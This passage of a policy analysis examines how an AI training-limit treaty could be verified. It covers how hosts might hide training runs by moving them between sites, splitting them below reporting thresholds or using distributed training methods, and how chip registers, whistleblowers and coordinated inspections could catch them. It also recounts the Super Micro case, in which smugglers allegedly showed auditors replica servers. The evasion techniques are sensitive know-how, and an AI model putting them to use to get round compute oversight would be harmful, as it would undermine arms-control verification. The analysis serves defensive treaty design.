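The simplest place to move a run is a sister site that isn't due for a visit. Choosing sites at random helps only if the run stays at one site. If a host has 12 sites and inspectors pick three at random each month, they have an 18 percent chance of missing a run that spends six months at one site. That chance is much higher if the host moves the run whenever inspectors announce a visit to its current site.

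The work can also go to a partner or a rented cloud, where the building and chips may not be in the host's name. Such arrangements are already normal in the industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips at the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users. The site has computing power equal to 446,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A declaration that named only the site and its owner would leave out OpenAI.

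Rented clusters can involve even more companies. In October 2026 WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that QTS owns the buildings and Zayo owns the optical fibre between them. A customer could run a training job across both buildings without owning anything in either.

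Finally, the host could use sites too small for the agreement to cover, or divide a run among several of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version of this called "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run across cloud providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold, and compares it to splitting a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid money-laundering checks.

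### How several sites can train one model

In ordinary training, groups of chips combine their gradients after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If a step takes ten seconds, each site needs a connection of about 160 gigabits a second, which normally requires dedicated fibre.

A method that researchers published in 2023, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), makes the exchanges rarer:

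1. Each site starts with a copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Its chips train that copy for many steps without contacting the other sites.
3. The site then sends out the total change in its weights since the last exchange.
4. A coordinating computer averages the changes from all the sites, updates the shared model and sends it back.

If the sites do this every 500 steps, 200 gigabytes move every 5,000 seconds, an average of about 0.3 gigabits a second. That is close to the average download speed of an American household, which Rahman (2026) gives as 0.31 gigabits a second in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

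But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each one learned. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DiLoCo's designers found only a small loss with up to 500 steps between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of copies, however. Going from one copy to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5, and a rough extrapolation to 10,000 copies suggests that training would take six times as many operations. Inspectors therefore have good reason to look first at a host's other large sites, since training across a handful of those would lose far less than training across thousands of small ones.

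In April 2026, Google DeepMind published a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, designed mainly to keep a run going when hardware fails. The sites no longer wait for each other, and the coordinating computer merges whatever updates have arrived. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that divided the model into 24 parts and exchanged one part at each step, which avoids the bursts of traffic caused by sending the whole model at once. With eight groups of chips, the method matched the quality of ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. This is better than Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 would suggest, but these models are small by current standards.

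Reinforcement learning can need even less contact between sites, because the chips that generate attempts can use slightly outdated weights. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which more than 800 participants' machines generated text for training elsewhere. Generation used four times as much computing power as training.

### The largest multi-site runs

The biggest training runs use buildings that are fairly close together and linked by very fast connections. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building. It trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). About 11 percent of the traffic passed between buildings, and Li and colleagues describe the chips as highly utilised. They are now preparing for runs across regions more than 200 kilometres apart. For these runs they consider only methods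 that leave the training calculation unchanged, so Meta would still exchange gradients at every step.

Meta's newer Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, links hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster spent more than 85 percent of its time on useful work during the main phase of training and more than 90 percent during reinforcement learning. An agreement would have to specify whether such a campus counts as one site or several. If each building were a separate site, a visit to one could miss most of the run.

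Some companies already connect sites much farther apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets its Fairwater data centres train models together. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* gives the distance between the first two as about 700 miles (1,100 kilometres). Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 percent of the normal speed, according to Aigazine's *Decentralized AI training*.

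Google's largest reported test of Decoupled DiLoCo used much slower connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can supply. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for ordinary training.

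Runs over the public internet are smaller still. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the level where the draft treaty's ban begins. Rahman adds that the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing and that compression made each data exchange 146 times smaller with negligible loss of quality.

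Every participant in that run had to hold the whole model, so the participant with the least memory limited the model's size. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a way around this limit, in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers. The company trained a model with 100 billion weights on 48 of Nvidia's A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65 percent of the speed of a single site, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. Even at full rated speed, a cluster this small would need more than two years to perform 10^24 operations.

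In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest ordinary runs. The computation used by internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI didn't expect them to catch up this decade. This gap is somewhat reassuring if an agreement limits only frontier training, but less so if it bans training from 10^24 operations, far below the frontier.

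A host using its own large sites is not limited to the public internet to connect them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that these limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, which gives developers an ordinary reason to link sites. Fast links between sites will soon be too common to count as evidence of a violation, but inspectors can still use them to decide which sites belong together.

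### Declarations by owner, and how small a site to cover

To catch work at affiliated sites, an agreement would need to require declarations by owner and user as well as by site. A host would list every facility it owns, controls or rents, and a cloud provider would list its large customers. Inspectors could then add up the chip-hours a developer used across all sites. They could also check the total against invoices, since a company that rents 10,000 chips to a developer for three months would have billing records. Shell companies could hide the link between a developer and a site, so inspectors would probably need to check ownership as banks already do.

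Small sites are a harder problem because an agreement has to exempt some of them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a modest site with 5,000 chips that could contribute to a large distributed run. Twenty such sites have as many chips as one site with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres if the host is a well-resourced state.

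The right threshold depends on what the agreement bans. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100 chips each would together reach 10^26 operations in about a month if splitting the run caused no slowdown. One such site would reach 10^24 in six days, so the draft treaty has to cover much smaller sites. It would require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s on their own would take about five years to reach 10^24.

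With a threshold that low, no inspectorate could regularly visit every group of 16 chips. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the world had AI computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s. Divided evenly, that would make about 3,100 sites with 5,000 chips each, or nearly a million groups of 16. The real numbers would be lower because most chips are in much larger clusters.

Even this threshold may not be enough. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training by using only sites too small to require registration, though at a higher cost. The simulation extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind its main efficiency estimates, which used at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion weights.

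Rahman proposes adding a memory threshold to the draft treaty's limit on computing power. A site would have to register if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits how large a model a site can hold, and Rahman estimates that a violator would then need about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality. An ordinary server with eight AI chips has about half the threshold amount of memory, so most small users would not have to register. Orion's method of dividing a model by layers would partly avoid the limit, but this would probably still be inefficient, because the method runs at 65 percent speed.

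### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, because many data centres can now work together as one and a secret site may be hard to find. A register that follows each chip from the factory, as Shavit proposed, should reveal a small site even if nobody has declared it. Splitting a run across sites also wastes computing power, so the host needs more chips and has to keep more of them off the register.

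A chip register partly answers Mueller's argument, the strongest sceptical one that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers. Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computer networks. A register doesn't require control of networks, as long as AI training continues to depend on specialised chips from a few suppliers.

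The register doesn't cover chips that owners bought before it began. Current chips can't report their location, and Rahman notes that manufacturers can't add this feature to many of the chips already in use. Those chips will stay useful for longer than they once did, because they can be combined with newer ones. Google's tests used two generations of chips in one run without harming the model. A register also records only who has a chip, so if the owner rents it to a different customer every week, inspectors need the provider's usage records too.

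Rahman rates the main countermeasures to training at many small sites as follows.

| Measure | Effect on companies and other non-state hosts | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
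| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. Rahman gives no measure a high rating against a state, but recommends the last four and expects them to work best together.

### Visiting linked sites on the same day

Inspectors would visit several sites at the same time to stop a host from showing them the same chips twice. When only the work moves, each site keeps its full set of chips, but inspectors still need same-day visits to secure the records at both ends of a connection before anyone can change them. If the sites keep tamper-evident records of their traffic, the data one site recorded sending to the other should match what the other recorded receiving. The host would also have to explain a transfer such as a terabyte sent an hour after the inspection was announced.

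A visit to one site may not interrupt the training run. In Google's tests, training continued after entire groups of chips dropped out, and those groups rejoined later. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network. But inspectors would need to know which sites to include, and a host that has hidden its connection to a partner will not have listed that partner.

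### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

If inspectors have only visited a site where nothing is hidden, their best chance of learning about the other site is from people. Somebody at the host planned the project, paid for the rented chips and assigned engineers to it. Inspectors could ask staff at the declared site which projects they worked on in the past year, where those jobs ran and which colleagues had moved elsewhere. In Iraq, Hussein Kamel's defection revealed more about the biological programme in a few weeks than years of visits had.

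Splitting the work among many sites requires more people to buy, install and repair equipment, so more people could report it. If each of n people who know about a violation has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 percent, a made-up figure for illustration, that chance would be 39 percent with 50 people and 95 percent with 300.

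The weak point is p, which a state can push close to zero. Iraq's nuclear programme stayed secret for years even though it had thousands of workers. Many of them may not have known what their work was for, and the others had reason to be afraid. Training at one large affiliated site would also require far fewer people than training across a network of small ones.

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. They expect all three to provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but call the effectiveness of each one unclear:

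- Whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.
- Interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie without getting caught. Inspectors can look for inconsistencies between accounts, and better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.
- Intelligence agencies can act without the host's consent, using informants, intercepted communications and hacking. Other countries then have trouble checking what the agencies report, and the host will see the spying as hostile.

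Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. The type of host may explain the difference. An engineer at a private company in a democracy can report a violation and find another job, while someone on a secret government project may risk prison. Rahman also points out that a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another.

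Rewards and legal protection could persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. By May 2026 the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a similar scheme for violations of chip export rules. Rahman proposes another for unauthorised training runs. An international scheme would also have to offer whistleblowers a safe place to live, since a reward is of little use to someone who can't leave the country.

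Intelligence agencies and auditors can also trace spending. Rahman expects purchases on the scale of a large run to be easy to detect when private companies make them in a market economy. But a state can route its purchases through the military budget, so other governments would have to rely more on informants and intercepted messages. A tip from any of these sources can justify a challenge inspection at the affiliated site. Finding one site in a network can produce evidence that exposes the others.

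## Dummy servers shown to auditors, 2025 and 2026

Visiting linked sites on the same day won't help if inspectors can't tell real hardware from fakes. The best-documented attempt to fool inspectors this way comes from an American smuggling case. Prosecutors say a group sent servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China and set up thousands of non-working replicas in Southeast Asia. The group allegedly showed the replicas to the manufacturer's auditors and later used some of them for a US government inspection.

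The manufacturer is Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Exporting the most advanced of these chips to China requires a US licence. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to evade that rule: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

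The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and that after Super Micro delivered them, a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg's reporters, citing anonymous sources, identified it as OBON, based in Bangkok. According to Hawkins and Lindberg's *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, American authorities have not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing.

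### The August 2025 count

Super Micro's sales to the buyer reached nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024. The sudden growth made its compliance staff suspicious, and they ordered an audit and paused shipments that October. They paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May.

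They also say that Liaw and Chang worked to get such holds removed. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* summarises the indictment, which alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the buyer's executives to control what auditors could see. He also allegedly helped produce false leases so that the buyer appeared to have enough data-centre space for everything it was ordering.

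The compliance team ordered another review in August 2025, which recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China and that the auditors were shown replicas. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, by CNN's Scannell, cites the indictment's allegation that one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer while Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas.

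The figure of 2,107 may well have been an accurate count of the server-shaped objects in the warehouse. If so, a more careful count would have given the same number, because a good replica is designed to pass a purely visual check.

FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) treats the case as a failure of companies policing themselves. That seems right, although the compliance team noticed the warning signs and stopped shipments twice before August. The buyer was at one point Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer. If the allegations are true, the compliance team failed partly because senior colleagues who wanted the sales could get its decisions reversed and influence who carried out the audit.

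### The Commerce Department's visit

In December 2025 the US Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, arranged its own check. This was a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer says they are.

Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the inspection. The Department of Justice says they unpacked some of the replicas from August, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection, and reports that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. According to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the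 visit.

It is not clear whether the officer believed any of this. The Department of Justice describes only "an attempt to pass an inspection". Some press accounts go further. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, writes that the group used the replicas to fool the Commerce Department. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that the inspector did not see the real servers, which would be true whether or not the replicas were convincing.

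The deception may not have worked. Hawkins and Lindberg, citing the indictment, report that the Commerce Department asked for a hold on all shipments to the buyer several days after the August audit. That was almost four months before the December visit, so officials were probably already suspicious when they arrived. The hold was still in force in March 2026, so even if the officer accepted the replicas, shipments had still not resumed by then.

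The buyer clearly knew that both checks were coming, much as Iraq often learned of inspections in advance. The second deception was quicker to prepare because the group could reuse the replicas. Having thousands of them made must have taken time, but by December the group only had to change the labels. It could therefore have managed with less notice than it needed in August.

### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

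Sun pleaded guilty in federal court in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, a date Reuters took from the court docket (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of 12 November, but the plea was clearly earlier, since Reuters had reported it a month before.

He admitted four conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. EconoTimes reports that he must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The judge is due to sentence him in September 2027.

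The plea makes it much more certain that a smuggling conspiracy existed. It doesn't settle every detail in the indictment, such as the friendly auditor, the false leases and the number of replicas, or prove anything against the other two defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. EconoTimes now gives his court date as 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

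### How the scheme came to light

When officials announced the charges, they did not say what had first made them suspicious, who ran the surveillance cameras in the warehouse, or when investigators got the recordings. The footage is strong evidence of the relabelling, but investigators may not have had it until after the visit.

The buyer's orders were probably the most useful early sign. Super Micro's staff reacted to the orders' rapid growth in 2024. OBON's purchases fell after the October pause, recovered in 2025 and climbed steeply in April and May, according to import records compiled by a trade-data company. A legitimate cloud company might have rushed its orders that spring too, because the United States was about to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand. The records were therefore a good reason to investigate but did not prove smuggling.

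A comparison with the buyer's data centres would have been harder to explain away. In May 2024 OBON had announced a small data centre in Bangkok. Assuming roughly that a server with eight AI chips costs $350,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion buys about 7,100 servers with 57,000 chips, which would need around 71 megawatts to run. Very few buildings have that much power available, and an electricity company would know if it was supplying one.

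On the same assumptions, the 2,107 servers counted in August were worth about $740 million, less than a third of the total. Even if all of them had been real, about 5,000 others would have been unaccounted for. Some may have been at other sites or outside the scope of the audit, but checking the buyer's story required comparing the count with everything Super Micro had sold to the buyer.

The false leases were apparently meant to answer this kind of question. An auditor can also easily verify a lease without the buyer's help by phoning the landlord, visiting the building, and asking how much power it has and who is using it.

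### Checks that a replica would fail

Turning the servers on would have exposed the August replicas, since they did not work. If all 2,107 were fake, checking one would have been enough. If the group had mixed in real servers so that only one in ten was fake, checking 29 at random would have given a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. At ten minutes each, one person could have done the 29 checks in about five hours.

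Stored servers are difficult to test because a warehouse may not have suitable power or cooling. However, starting a server briefly takes less of both than running it normally. An auditor could also bring a power supply or travel with the selected servers to a nearby data centre.

A more elaborate replica might contain a cheap computer that shows a convincing start-up screen. To detect it, the auditor could give the chips a short calculation that only real AI chips could finish in the time allowed. The auditor should also compare the serial numbers stored in the hardware with the outside labels and the factory's records, which would expose labels that had been moved.

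Stickers were already known to be unreliable. Around the beginning of 2025, Saleem, a technology reporter, reported that Nvidia had asked Super Micro to investigate how China had obtained Nvidia's chips, including the use of forged server serial numbers. Smugglers have also used labels to disguise real hardware. In a separate case in Houston, prosecutors say Nvidia products were stripped of their markings at a warehouse and relabelled with an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

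Opening a few cases and weighing them would be cheaper than a power test, though a carefully made dummy might pass both. Photographs are much weaker evidence, especially from a broker with an interest in the result. They show only what the broker chose to photograph, and an auditor working from them can't pick up a server or walk to the back of the room.

None of these tests helps if the auditor is willing to ignore signs of deception. Super Micro could have sent two people who did not normally work together, chosen them from outside the sales organisation and paid all their expenses itself. It could also have required one of them to pick the servers to inspect after arriving. The buyer would then have had to corrupt both people or make every replica good enough to pass inspection.

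Chips that report their location would have been of limited use here. Servers send no reports while they are switched off in boxes or on their way to China, so a missing report alone would not have distinguished the two. A rule that stored chips must be switched on every few weeks would fix this. It would also make owners explain why they were keeping such expensive hardware unused.

More seriously, a power test shows only that the chips are present on the day of the test. The Next Web cites a report in Tom's Hardware accusing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of using "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then sending the chips onward. The accusation is unproven. If it is true, the chips were real and working when the auditors saw them, and only a later visit or continuous monitoring would have caught the move.

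### Warehouses and working data centres

The Super Micro case involved export checks on a company's stored goods. Inspectors under an AI treaty would visit working data centres, possibly run by a state. These differences would make their job easier in some ways and harder in others.

A non-working replica would be much easier to find in a running data centre. It would draw no power, give off no heat and send nothing over the network, so inspectors could compare the number of servers with the site's electricity records. The host would need hardware that imitated all three at once. Stored servers are not expected to be running, so in a warehouse the group only had to imitate the outside of a box.

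A state would also be a much more capable opponent. Sun and his partner worked in a rented warehouse where cameras filmed them, and the alleged plot depended on private companies, shipping firms and brokers who could later turn against one another. A government could use its own factories, guards and buildings, and could threaten anyone who might talk. It might also refuse to let inspectors open or switch on equipment, claiming this would expose military secrets or damage the servers.

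Treaty inspectors would not be working for the company that profits from the sale, which removes one problem that Super Micro's auditors faced. They could still be bribed or threatened, or have friends at the site. They might also have to establish what the chips had been computing, while an export check only establishes whether the chips are still where they should be.

The case is therefore weak evidence of how often states would try such a trick or how often it would work. But if the prosecutors' account is right, private smugglers thought it worthwhile to make thousands of imitation servers to get past auditors, so an inspectorate shouldn't assume a state would find the idea too elaborate.

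### Changes at Super Micro and Nvidia

Super Micro ended its relationship with Sun and put Liaw and Chang on leave. Liaw then left the board. The company appointed DeAnna Luna to run compliance and began reviewing its export controls. Luna reports to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*). The review's findings go straight to the independent directors.

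An investigation led by two of those directors ended in August 2026. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers. They found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the scheme or that Super Micro had sold restricted products to banned buyers. The company dismissed or disciplined some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

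An earlier investigation shows why a clean result deserves some caution. In 2024, after Super Micro's accounting firm resigned, a director reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export rules. Prosecutors say the smuggling was already under way by then. Because the accountants had picked out the 11 transactions rather than sampling at random, the review could not show that the rest of the company's exports were clean.

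In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with helping to forge documents for illegal server exports to China. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the 130 servers in that case allegedly reached China.

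Nvidia's public position has also changed. In March, Gizmodo recalled that the company had dismissed reports of similar smuggling schemes as "far-fetched" the previous December. After the charges, Nvidia said it does not service or support smuggled systems. On 30 November 2026 it announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board. That should make it harder for a sales executive to overrule the officer, though the defendant whom prosecutors consider the leader in the Super Micro case was a member of that company's board.

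### Licences and the scale of smuggling

In the months before the indictment, the United States loosened some of its export rules. It began allowing Nvidia to sell less powerful chips to China in December 2025, and in January it began deciding case by case on older AI hardware. Congress meanwhile increased the budget of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau by 23 percent for 2026 and set aside money for enforcing the chip rules.

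EconoTimes reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A Thai buyer would now need permission before receiving the chips, so officials could investigate the buyer while they still controlled the hardware.

Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because investigators see mainly the cases they catch. The Next Web cites a Financial Times estimate that China obtained about $1 billion of advanced AI processors in the three months after the last major tightening of US controls. Prosecutors say servers worth about half that amount went through a single buyer in roughly three weeks. The periods may not match, and a server costs more than the chips inside it, but the comparison suggests that missing one buyer could make a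 national estimate badly wrong.

Even one such buyer would matter to an AI agreement. If all the servers in the $2.5 billion estimate above held H100s and ended up in one data centre, they could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks, a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins.

Licences will help only if officials check what buyers tell them. The buyer in this case allegedly had false leases ready for Super Micro's auditors and could have attached the same leases to a licence application. Officials could contact the landlord and the power company before approving a large order, then visit the site once the servers are supposed to be running.
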